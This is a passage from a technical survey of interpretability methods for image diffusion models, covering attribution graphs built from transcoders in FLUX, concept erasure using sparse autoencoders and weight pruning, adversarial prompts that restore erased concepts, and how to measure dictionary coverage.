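Shabalin and colleagues also steered FLUX by adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream in a rectangle of image positions. The effect often matched the images that activate the feature, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image generated from "A cartoon" but not the one from "A person". Subtracting a feature removed only small details and required much more complex prompts.

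They steered during only the first five of seven steps, because steering at every step left visible artefacts. They suggest that the results depend on the prompt because a feature may work only within a neighbourhood of related images. Or one edit at one layer may be too weak, since Surkov and colleagues got good results in FLUX by repeating the edit at every layer from 18 onwards. Either way, the examples support the warning in *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that being able to interpret a feature does not establish that it can control generation.

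### Why an MLP breaks the trail

Steering a feature shows its effects, but not what activated it. To find the cause, one would trace the feature back to features in earlier layers, but the MLPs in between make this difficult.

In a hypothetical example, an MLP neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the values of two earlier SAE features, and a later feature depends on that neuron. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if y is 1, but has no effect if y is 0. The strength of the link from x to the later feature therefore depends on y. A real MLP has thousands of such neurons, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that an SAE feature is not guaranteed to correspond to only a few of them.

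One can still measure the link on a particular input, but the result may not generalize to other inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature in one sentence. Testing that sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname has no effect in some other sentences.

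Their solution is a transcoder, a wide MLP that learns to predict the original MLP's output from its input while keeping few of its hidden entries active. Each hidden entry is a feature with an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. If one MLP's output reaches a later one through the residual stream alone, feature i of the first transcoder contributes

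$$z_i\,\big(f^{\text{dec}}_i\cdot f^{\text{enc}}_j\big)$$

to feature j of the second. The activation z_i depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. The ReLU hasn't disappeared. It now acts on each feature's total separately, and the contributions simply add up before it is applied.

The same sum would work without approximation for the MLP's own neurons, which also have input weights and an output direction. The argument for using transcoders instead is that far fewer parts are active at once and each should be easier to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the interpretability of transcoder features with that of SAE features, not neurons. They examined 50 random features of each kind from a language model without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

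A transcoder is still a substitute for the real MLP. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a caution from the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict the MLP's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. Any path found through transcoders therefore needs to be tested in the original network.

### Transcoders for FLUX

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov brought transcoders to FLUX schnell in *DifFRACT*. They trained 32 of them, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. The loss is

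$$\mathcal L=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x,t)\|^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(x)_j\big)}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\|z\|_1,$$

where TC is the transcoder and t the denoising step. Dividing by the variance matters because the typical size of an MLP's output varies about thirteenfold between blocks, streams and steps. Giving the transcoder the denoising step made almost no difference in the image stream. Without it, a text-stream transcoder had about twice the error in one block and needed several times as many active features in another.

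To compare transcoders with SAEs, the researchers trained both with identical architectures at an early, a middle and a late block. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. At equal sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate or slightly more accurate in both streams at all three blocks, even though the SAEs had the target as their input.

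The trained image-stream transcoders were imperfect in both accuracy and sparsity. They left 4 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained and had 82 to 605 features active per position. When transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs, the generated images kept their composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

The features change with depth. In the image stream, those in block 6 responded to edges, lattices and colours. Those in block 12 responded to cat eyes, hands gripping something, and reflections and cast shadows regardless of the object. By block 18 they responded to the layout of the scene, such as the surface that objects stand on. Text features, by contrast, responded to recognisable phrases in block 6 but mostly to the end-of-sequence token in block 18, perhaps because the image stream had already taken over the content. The researchers displayed 256 features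 per transcoder, chosen for strong and frequent activation, so the typical feature may be harder to interpret.

### A model frozen on one prompt

Transcoders alone are not enough to trace a feature, because attention and normalisation are also non-linear. Mazur and colleagues therefore run FLUX once on a prompt, store the results, and build a linear copy of one denoising step. LayerNorm divides each activation by its own spread, and they fix this divisor at its value from that run. They also fix the attention weights, so attention becomes a fixed weighted average of the values. They replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the stored error. The copy gives the same output as the original for this prompt, apart from rounding.

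The target is one feature at one position, and h is its value before the ReLU. In the linear copy, h is a constant b plus a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, and the inputs from the prompt and the noisy image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies such a method to a language model that accepts images, gives the general form: the contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. For FLUX, a source feature i at position p contributes

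$$A_i(p)=z_i(p)\,\big(g(p)\odot \mathrm{gate}\big)^{T} f^{\text{dec}}_i .$$

The gradient vector g(p) gives the change in h per unit change in each coordinate of the residual stream after the source's block. The gate is a vector of factors by which FLUX scales the MLP's output at this step, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

In an invented example, the target is a feature for red areas. A text feature for "stop sign" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A second feature, for red objects, contributes 1.2. A feature for "white" has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.9, so it contributes −0.9. The transcoder errors add 0.2. The sum, h − b, is 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0.

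In FLUX, attention usually lies between the source and the target, and its weights are fixed only for this prompt. The graph therefore applies to only one prompt and one step, and loses much of the generality that motivated transcoders in language models. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also shows where information moved but not why the model attended there. The graph excludes the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, so it cannot explain how a feature goes on to affect the final image.

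### Building and pruning the graph

A single backward pass from the target gives all its direct sources. The program keeps those whose contribution is at least 0.001 in absolute value, then repeats the procedure for the sources that seem most influential, 50 at a time, up to 1,000 passes. It groups the features it never reached into extra error nodes. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics card.

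The graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because each source appears separately at each position. Merging the positions reduces this to about 900, though a feature that strengthens the target at one position and weakens it at another may then appear unimportant. The program keeps all the error nodes and the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence within each stream, leaving a median of 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges. Because these graphs are still too large to read in full, the researchers inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each.

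For text features, the remaining feature nodes account for 84 percent of h − b, which is a single number in the network. For image features, they account for only 46 percent, and error nodes account for 30 percent.

To check the graphs against the original model, the researchers removed single features from it and measured how others changed. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 in graphs of image features and 0.55 in graphs of text features. This is decent evidence that the stronger links are real, but many individual links could still be wrong, particularly the weaker ones in the text stream.

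In the graphs for FLUX schnell's four steps, the text stream's share of the attribution across 20 image features fell from 90 percent at the first step to 5 percent at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of images, while doing so in the last two removed it from none of 36. Tinaz and colleagues had likewise found that early edits determine where objects go.

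### The case of the white stop sign

FLUX schnell usually draws a red object when prompted for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate. Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature for red areas in block 10 and found two opposing influences from the text stream. Features associated with red things were active on the words "stop sign" and raised the red feature's activation, while features for the requested colour lowered it, usually by less.

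To correct the colour, they multiplied the red feature's activation by −80 at every position and step, a much stronger intervention than switching it off. This alone fixed the colour in fewer than half of the 30 images for each prompt. When they also did the same to three associated text features from the graph, 26 to 30 of the 30 images had the right colour.

Four features might do better than one simply because there are more of them, so the researchers tested other ways of choosing the three features used alongside the red one, on eight prompts with 30 images each. One rule chose the features most active on the prompt, another chose those whose activation differed most from their activation on a neutral prompt, and the third chose those most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts (co-activation).

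| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three most active | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and three by contrast | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

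The graph clearly improves on the red feature alone. Its 5.4-point lead over co-activation in producing the right colour is not statistically significant. The main difference is how often the object survives.

The features chosen using the graph destroyed the object in 33 of 240 images (13.8 percent). These included all 30 images of a blue strawberry, so only three failures came from the other seven prompts. The features chosen by co-activation destroyed the object in 52 images, at least 22 of them from those seven prompts. The graph's selection therefore seems more precise, but eight prompts are few, and the researchers first tried the graph's features on three of them.

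The test also used only one edit strength, and a weaker edit might have spared more objects under co-activation without losing much colour. The activation-based rules ran automatically, while the graph set consisted of sources the researchers had recognised as associated with red. Part of the graph set's advantage may therefore come from their reading of the labels, although allowing people to use such judgement is arguably the purpose of having readable parts.

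### Judging the edits blind

The colour test was one of ten experiments in which people judged the images without knowing which edit had produced them. For each pair of original and edited images, they answered one question by choosing from a fixed list. Three annotators judged five of the experiments, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.71 to 0.80. The other five, including the colour test, had only one annotator. A vision-language model then labelled all ten again.

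These experiments compare an edit suggested by a graph with a simpler one:

| Outcome | Edit suggested by the graph | Simpler edit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball bat loses its identity but keeps its shape | 87.5% (features for related words) | 27.1% (features for the bat itself) |
| Dog turns into a cat | 36.1% (dog features and a cat-suppressing feature) | 2.8% (dog features only) |
| Water or mirror stays intact when its reflection weakens or disappears | 86.4% (earlier reflection feature) | 37.5% (later reflection feature) |

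The bat result is the clearest example of what a graph can add. The useful features were active on words such as "batter" and "glove", not on "baseball bat", so a search for features that respond to the bat would have missed them. The result held in the same direction whether people or the vision-language model judged the pictures, but the figure was 87.5 percent with people and 37.5 percent with the model, because the model still detected a bat in many pictures where people saw a plain stick.

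The dog test has a different weakness. The joint edit suppressed the dog features at a strength of −20, compared with −60 when they were edited alone, so the two edits differed in suppression strength as well as in whether the cat-suppressing feature was inverted. That feature is active on the word "dog" and has negative links to cat features. Inverting it alone never produced a cat, which fits the idea that suppressing the dog features and inverting this one are both necessary.

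For reflections, the graph traced back from a feature in block 12 to a similar one in block 11, and editing the block-11 feature gave a cleaner result. Suppressing two other block-11 features that had little weight in the graph left all 85 images unchanged, so it is unlikely that just any edit of that strength would have worked.

Other cases show that a readable feature may give little control over the image. On prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream had features for emptiness, but amplifying them left only 12.5 percent of images without a cat, compared with 8.75 percent without the edit. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 images. Amplifying the feature for "five" in prompts for five objects raised the average count from 5.31 to 6.44.

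These cases came from an exploratory search in which the researchers looked at about 2,000 features, roughly one in 800 of those they trained, and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the edit later worked, and they published the failures. This reduces the risk that they selected only the successes, but we still don't know how often a graph for a randomly chosen feature would suggest anything useful. They also didn't build graphs from MLP neurons, so the argument for an advantage over single units still rests on readability.

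### FLUX dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Mazur and colleagues repeated the colour test on FLUX dev, which they ran for 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer with 24 blocks. They trained new transcoders for each model and chose new features. The vision-language model did all the labelling, and the comparison covers only images that it judged to be red before the edit:

| Model | Requested colour, graph | Requested colour, co-activation | Destroyed, graph | Destroyed, co-activation |
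|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

The graph's advantage is larger on the two new models than on the one for which the researchers developed the method, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary. The vision-language model's ratings are imperfect, but on FLUX schnell they showed a smaller difference in destroyed objects than the annotator's did, so there is no sign that they exaggerate the graph's advantage. Even so, an edit that ruins one object in three, as on Stable Diffusion 3.5, is not a practical way to correct colours.

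FLUX dev showed the same shift from text to image during denoising. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the image stream's share of the attribution rose from 9 percent to only 64 percent. At the first step, half of that model's attribution came from the encoded prompt without passing through any transcoder feature, so the graph shows less of how the prompt takes effect. The graph also covers only the prompted pass of classifier-free guidance.

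## Removing a concept from generated images

A company that releases an image generator may want it to stop producing nudity or imitating a living artist, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. It is a stricter test of control than adding something to an image, because the target has to disappear whatever the prompt asks for and everything else has to stay. Switching off tree units in a GAN roughly achieved this, but that GAN generated only images of churches.

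UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark for concept erasure that covers 20 objects and 50 styles. It includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them and classifiers that label the generated images. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images prompted with the removed concept that the classifier no longer labels as that concept. Two retention scores measure the share of images prompted with other concepts that the classifier still labels correctly, one for concepts of the same kind and one for concepts of the other kind. If "dogs" is removed, the first score covers the other 19 objects and the second covers the 50 styles.

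### One dictionary for fifty steps

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained each SAE on activations from all 50 denoising steps, instead of training a separate SAE for each step. To choose which blocks to use, Cywiński and Deja removed the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Removing one block in the up path damaged objects most, and removing the next one took away almost all of the style. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on each of these two blocks, with 20,480 features and about 32 active at each position. The SAEs left 18 and 20 percent of the variance unexplained.

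To find the features for a concept c, the program compares images that contain c with images that don't. At each step, it gives every feature an importance score of the same form as RIEBench's, which is the feature's share of the total activity in images with c minus its share in images without c. Nearly all features score close to zero. For a style, the program keeps only the highest-scoring feature at each step, and for an object it keeps about two on average.

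During generation, the program changes a selected feature wherever its value s_i exceeds its average over the whole validation set:

$$s_i \;\rightarrow\; \gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,s_i,\qquad \gamma<0.$$

Here μ_i(c) is the feature's average value at that step on images that contain the concept, and γ sets the strength of the edit. The decoder then converts the code back into an activation, and the method adds the SAE's original reconstruction error to preserve what the SAE didn't capture. In an invented example, a feature averages 0.5 on pictures of bears and has the value 0.8 at one position. With γ = −30, its new value is −30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −12. This is well below zero, so the edit pushes the activation in the direction opposite to the feature. Setting γ to −1 was enough for every style, but the objects needed values between −1 and −30, which Cywiński and Deja tuned for each object.

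The table compares the results with those of two methods that fine-tune the model's weights. ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept, and SalUn trains only the weights that seem most relevant to the concept.

| Method | Target | Target no longer recognised | Same kind retained | Other kind retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| SalUn | Style | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
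| ESD | Style | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| SAeUron | Object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | Object | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | Object | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |

Erasure methods need to be scored on retention as well as removal. ESD removes objects more often than SAeUron, but it also ruins about half of the pictures that should have stayed the same. SAeUron has the best balance of removal and retention on styles, but it is clearly behind SalUn on objects. After SAeUron removes an object, the classifier fails to recognise the style in nearly a quarter of the pictures.

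Image quality shows the same contrast. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, re-ran SAeUron from its published checkpoints and reported an FID of 1.3 for removing styles and 124 for removing objects. Their overall figure for the method, 62.7, averages the two and so understates how much removing objects disturbs the images.

Unlearning accuracy can't distinguish a clean removal from a ruined picture. If a picture contains no recognisable object and the classifier picks one of the 20 object classes at random, it will miss the target 95 percent of the time, and each miss counts as a successful removal.

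The SAEs also had an advantage because Cywiński and Deja built the training prompts from the benchmark's own objects and styles. They used 80 prompts for each object and repeated each prompt in all 50 styles. When they trained an SAE on only half the styles, it removed 99.8 percent of those but only 51 percent of the others. The finding of one feature per style therefore applies to SAEs trained on images in those styles, and an SAE trained on general images may not isolate the styles as well.

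### Deleting weights instead

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) removes concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without a dictionary. It finds the MLP neurons that respond to a concept and deletes some of their connections. The method needs only pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat".

Each MLP has a hidden layer of neurons and a matrix W that carries their activations to the output. The weight W_ij connects neuron j to output i. Its importance for a set of prompts is

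$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\;\|h_j\|,$$

where ‖h_j‖ measures how active neuron j is over all the prompts and image positions. Chavhan and colleagues delete a weight if it meets two conditions. It must be among the most important 1 or 2 percent of the weights leading to its output when the prompts contain the concept, and it must be more important for those prompts than for the plain ones. They make this selection at each of roughly the first ten steps, combine the results, and set all the selected weights to zero for good.

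The factor |W_ij| is the same for both sets of prompts, so the second condition holds whenever neuron j is more active with the concept than without it. This condition therefore selects neurons, but the first selects individual weights, so a neuron can lose its connection to one output and keep its connection to another. Chavhan and colleagues call the deleted weights "skilled neurons", which suggests whole units.

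The deletions removed styles, objects and nudity. For ten object classes, an image classifier recognised the removed class in 1.8 percent of pictures on average and the other classes in 80 percent. Removing an artist's style slightly worsened results on ordinary captions, where FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9 and CLIP similarity to the caption fell from 31.3 to 29.9.

The method was also tested on gender bias. It uses prompts such as "a man" and "a woman" to find weights associated with one gender, then deletes them to make the model draw the other. This reversed the apparent gender of people in 35 professions 87 percent of the time. Sometimes the person disappeared from the image, mostly in professions that the model strongly associates with one gender.

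Object removal had a similar side effect. When they removed the English springer, a breed of spaniel, a few related breeds disappeared too.

### Features against weights

SAeUron changes far fewer parts, can be undone more easily, and costs more to set up:

| | ConceptPrune | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Under 3% of the weights in the MLPs' output matrices | About one or two features in one block |
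| When | Once, in the stored weights | At every step, during generation |
| Preparation | A few passes through the model, no training | 28 hours of training for the object SAE and 59 for the style SAE, on one graphics card |
| Undoing it | Restore the deleted weights | Disconnect the SAE |

In a network of this size, the deleted weights number in the hundreds of thousands or more, too many to inspect one by one, but a person can look at two features before switching them off. Cywiński and Deja show that the features for rabbits were active on rabbits' faces and ears.

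The difference is smaller than the counts suggest, though. Each feature is a direction across all 1,280 channels of the block, so changing one feature changes many channels at once. Training the SAE has already grouped them. The count also isn't always this small. Cassano and colleagues report that SAeUron needed 205 features to suppress nudity.

Whether a removal should be reversible depends on who has the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can turn an SAE on for some users and off for others. If it publishes the model, anyone can leave out the SAE, but deleted weights are not in the published file. Chavhan and colleagues present the permanence of deleting weights as an advantage for that reason.

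These results don't show whether ConceptPrune or SAeUron removes concepts better. Cywiński and Deja leave ConceptPrune out of their comparisons, as do the later SAE papers on erasure by Cassano and colleagues and by Lei and Yao. Both methods have results on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, but the measures differ. ConceptPrune reduced the number of prompts that produced nudity from 796 to 47 (94 percent), while SAeUron reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 743 to 18 (98 percent).

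But those papers used different versions of Stable Diffusion and counted different things. Both also tested UCE, a method that edits the cross-attention weights directly, and reported reductions of 86 percent (Chavhan and colleagues) and 76 percent (Cassano and colleagues). Since UCE's results differed by ten points between the two protocols, the four-point gap between ConceptPrune and SAeUron means very little.

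### One dictionary for four blocks

SAEs trained separately for different blocks or steps don't share a feature numbering. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single dictionary across 50 steps of the SDXL base model and the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues had studied. It has 10,240 features, with 20 active at each position.

The updates from different blocks have different sizes and statistics. The program therefore divides each update by the typical size for its block and then applies a correction specific to that block:

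$$A_b(x)=x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U_bV_b\,x.$$

U_b and V_b have rank r = 16, so the correction can adjust only 16 directions out of 1,280. Another term, which depends mostly on the denoising step, raises or lowers each feature's score. All blocks and steps then use the same encoder and the same decoder directions.

Averaged over the four blocks, this dictionary left 40.0 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2 percent for the four separate SAEs from Surkov and colleagues. The comparison is uneven because Lei and Yao ran the separate SAEs on one-step generation and their own on 50 steps. Surkov and colleagues also measured only about 27 percent unexplained on average for their SAEs, with 20 active features. One dictionary seems able to serve all four blocks with about a quarter of the parameters (28 million against 105 million), but it would take a fairer test to show that it reconstructs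 them better.

With a shared numbering, researchers can also follow a concept through the network. For most concepts, down.2.1 had the largest share of the activity throughout denoising, but its share generally fell over time while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew.

To remove a concept, Lei and Yao select ten features in each block using SAeUron's score. They exclude any feature that is active more than 90 percent of the time, then subtract a multiple of what each selected feature contributes. For nudity, the multiple is 5 for the highest-ranked feature and smaller for the others. A multiple of 5 would turn a contribution of 1 into −4. A limit on the total change at each step can reduce the amounts subtracted.

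On 142 of the I2P prompts, the number of images flagged by a nudity detector fell from 59 to 1. The best rival method left 16, but the figures for the rivals come from another paper, *Empty SPACE* (2026), so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. Lei and Yao's own before-and-after test avoids this problem. It used 139 I2P prompts whose original images the detector had flagged, and after the edit the detector flagged one.

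The detector also counts bellies, armpits and feet. These made up 65 of the 96 detections in the original images for the 142 prompts, and the one that remained after the edit was a foot.

Lei and Yao give no figure for damage to unrelated content. For the edited images, they report no FID, retention score or comparison with the prompt. The nudity detector doesn't measure this damage either, since even a blank picture would pass it. Their examples suggest that some damage occurs. After they suppressed a horse or a motorcycle, something else, such as a person, could appear in its place with the same outline. When they removed a green truck, its green spread into the background. One feature was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove one of these animals may affect the other two.

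Lei and Yao found styles harder to remove than objects, the opposite of what happened with SAeUron. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened the five styles they tried but didn't fully remove them. They think this is because a style such as cyberpunk is spread over lighting, colour and reflections across the whole scene, and because the rule against frequently active features can discard some of the relevant ones.

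Training data may be another reason. SAeUron's dictionary was trained on thousands of pictures in the styles it later removed, using a model fine-tuned on them. SharedSAE's dictionary was trained on 10,000 captions of everyday photographs, which probably include little cyberpunk. If so, the benchmark is a large part of why SAeUron removes styles easily.

### Adding labels to the training

An ordinary SAE may split "flowers" over several features, and someone who wants to remove flowers then has to find the right combination. Cassano and colleagues avoid this search by telling the SAE during training which feature should represent which concept. They start from an SAE trained without labels and assign each of the benchmark's 70 objects and styles to the feature with the highest importance score. They then continue training with an extra loss for every concept c present in the picture:

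$$-\log \sigma(v_c),$$

where v_c is the assigned feature's score before TopK, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the score is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training pushes the feature to be active whenever its concept is present. Another term discourages object features and style features from being active together, and an L1 penalty keeps the rest of the code sparse.

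This made objects easier to remove. In tests by Cassano and colleagues, unlearning accuracy rose from 87.2 percent with SAeUron to 94.7 percent, retention of other objects from 85.6 to 91.4 percent, and retention of styles from 74.1 to 88.5 percent. SalUn's average over the three scores was still higher. Labels made almost no difference when removing styles, where a single feature was already enough. Tuning also required fewer tests, with 7 strengths to try for each concept, compared with 210 combinations of strength and number of features for SAeUron.

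In the nudity test, steering one feature left 47 detections, and steering two with a multiplier of −600 left 9. SAeUron left 18 using 205 features. The published table lists identical scores for the one-feature and two-feature edits on both image quality and prompt match. This would be a surprising coincidence for edits of such different strength, so it is unclear how the stronger edit affected either measure.

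The labels don't stop similar concepts from interfering. Cats and dogs had the same top feature at ten denoising steps in SAeUron, and the main version of SAEmnesia did no better. The damage also grows as more concepts are erased. After SAEmnesia erased nine objects, average retention was 61 percent, compared with 48 percent for SAeUron, so many unrelated images still came out wrong. In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, labels raised unlearning accuracy from 14 to 64 percent but cut retention of other objects from 86 to 45 percent. These figures are rough because the classifiers had been trained on images from another model.

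Labelled training gives up the chance to discover what the model represents. If an unsupervised SAE produces a feature for flowers, that is some evidence that the model represents flowers as a direction, but when the training loss rewards such a feature, its existence shows mainly that the optimisation worked. The set of concepts is also fixed in advance, as it was in network dissection, though for a different reason. For styles left out of the labelled training, unlearning accuracy was 53 percent, compared with 51 percent for SAeUron.

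He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, add the labels later and leave the SAE as it is. They trained an SAE on the bottleneck of diffusion models for faces, churches and animals. Then, for each attribute, such as smiling, they learned a linear map from the SAE's code z to a change in the activation:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta.$$

Training adjusts W_Δ until the edited picture has changed in the intended way, as measured by CLIP. The features with the largest weights are then those associated with smiling, and He and colleagues edit pictures using only those features. They use the edits to probe what the features mean and do not propose them as a way to remove concepts.

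The editing precision ratio is the change in the target attribute divided by the average change in the other attributes, as measured by classifiers. A ratio of 1 means that the edit changed the target no more than it changed the others on average. For smiling, CASL reached 4.5 and the best of five other editing methods reached 3.4. For "big nose", CASL reached 1.06 and the best rival reached 1.04. For smiling, big nose, young and beards, the ratio varied between images by much more than CASL's lead.

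The direction that CASL (He et al.) adds to the activation comes from W_Δ, not from the SAE's decoder. That direction was trained to produce a smile, so a successful edit doesn't show that the feature's own decoder direction would produce one. The method learns its dictionary without labels, but it doesn't provide the direct causal test that steering with a decoder direction does.

### Attacks, and edits to the prompt

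An erased concept can come back if someone finds the right prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that has access to the model, searches for five tokens (words or pieces of words) that restore the concept when placed in front of a prompt. Cywiński and Deja found that the attack had little effect on SAeUron's removal of styles. In a test on objects by Cassano and colleagues, the attack lowered SAeUron's unlearning accuracy from 83.7 to 34.2 percent, and that of their own labelled SAE from 97.6 to 57.5 percent.

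Cywiński and Deja, who saw a similar drop, say that most of these attacks fail to bring the object back. The attack makes up to 40 attempts and counts as successful as soon as the classifier labels a picture as the object. If the pictures contain no object and the classifier guesses at random among 20 classes, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 40 independent guesses will be right. Consistent with this, the pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name barely changed after a successful attack, from 0.233 to 0.240. Their explanation is convincing, but it applies equally to the unlearning accuracy before the attack, which counts pictures with no recognisable object as successes.

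The same attack succeeded against ConceptPrune 2 percent of the time for Van Gogh's style, between 0 and 34 percent for four objects, and 65 percent for nudity. These figures can't be compared with SAeUron's because Chavhan and colleagues used a classifier with many more classes for the objects, which made correct guesses by chance much rarer.

Some methods work on the prompt. *Concept Steerers* (2025), as Cassano and colleagues describe it, trains SAEs on the output of the text encoder and edits the concept there, before cross-attention passes it to the image. This changes the U-Net's input but not its ability to draw the concept. Cassano and colleagues consider such edits weaker against attacks that exploit the deeper layers, though they are describing a competitor and did not test it. *Finding DoRI*, a study of memorised images, gives their view some independent support, since it found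 that widely different text embeddings can trigger the same picture. An edit to the text embedding also applies to the whole prompt, so it can't be confined to one part of the image. The success of such an edit is better evidence of how the text encoder represents a concept than of how the diffusion model draws it.

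## How much of the model a dictionary covers

Researchers use "coverage" for several different quantities, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another. One is explained variance, which is always 100 percent for single units because together they make up the activation. Another is utilisation, the share of a dictionary's features that are ever active. Features that are never active cover nothing, but utilisation describes the dictionary more than the model.

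Concept coverage is the share of concepts on a given list that have a usable unit or feature. Network dissection's count of unique detectors is one such measure. Training an SAE requires no list, but naming its features afterwards does, whether the list is a segmentation model's classes or the words a language model knows. Concepts missing from the list don't count towards either method's coverage.

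A dictionary of a generator's activations does not reveal what the generator fails to draw. If a model never draws fences, even a perfect dictionary may contain no fence feature. Finding such an omission requires comparing the model's pictures with real ones.

### Accurate reconstructions from little-used dictionaries

Xu and colleagues measured explained variance and utilisation in 150 SAEs for diffusion transformers. They trained one for every combination of two one-step generators (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers, three sparsity rules (an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the input. Each dictionary had 18,432 features, 16 times the number of channels in an activation.

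A TopK SAE at layer 2 of Nitro explained 99.97 percent of the variance, but only 1.5 percent of its features, about 280, were active at any point in a stretch of 256,000 training activations. Since 64 of those were active at every position, the representation was hardly sparse. In all 30 matched comparisons, SAEs at layer 26 explained less variance and used a larger share of their features than those at layer 2. On SANA-Sprint, one TopK SAE at layer 26 used all its features and explained 85 percent of the variance.

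The explained variance here is also generous because Xu and colleagues pool the variance over all channels, so reproducing constant differences between channels raises the score. Suppose one channel takes the values 99 and 101 equally often, and another takes −1 and 1. An SAE that always returned the averages, 100 and 0, would explain 99.96 percent of the pooled variance but none of the variation between positions. Diffusion transformers have a few channels with much larger values than the rest, so these scores are probably not comparable with those of the U-Net dictionaries.

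The most useful change in preparation was centring, or starting the SAE's offset at the average activation (or the geometric median) instead of zero. It raised utilisation in every matched comparison, probably because a large shared average otherwise dominates every feature's score, so the same few features score highest everywhere. For TopK at layer 14 of Nitro, centring raised utilisation from 66 to 96 percent but explained variance only from 97.2 to 97.3 percent, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed the difference.

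Xu and colleagues also checked whether features were active often enough to inspect. They sampled 184 features from each dictionary and counted those active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. In the layer-2 example above, only one feature passed. The test can reject features for rare concepts. For example, a fire hydrant feature active in 3 percent of images would fail.

### Finding a feature by description

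A user who wants a red dress needs to know which of the 18,432 features to add. The rest of *D-Scope* is a way to find it without writing a label for every feature. For each feature i, the program collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and averages their vectors from SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder of the same kind as CLIP:

$$v_i=\nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E(P_{ij})\big)\Big).$$

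P_ij is a patch, a_ij the feature's activation there, E the image encoder, and ν scales a vector to length one. The query is also a vector, r, and the program picks the feature whose average patch vector is closest to it:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i\; r\cdot v_i .$$

In direct retrieval, r is the text vector t(q) of the description q. Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference description first, such as "dress":

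$$r=\nu\big(t(q)-t(q_{\text{base}})\big).$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, "dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). One feature responds to dresses and has an average patch vector of (1, 0). Another responds to red things and has an average patch vector of (0, 1). Direct retrieval with "red dress" scores them 0.8 and 0.6, so it picks the dress feature, which does not help change the colour. The contrastive query is (−0.32, 0.95), so it picks the red feature.

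The vocabulary is open because the user supplies it with each search. But the search always returns a feature, even if the dictionary has none for the concept, so getting a result is not evidence of coverage until someone tests the feature.

### One feature against a dense direction

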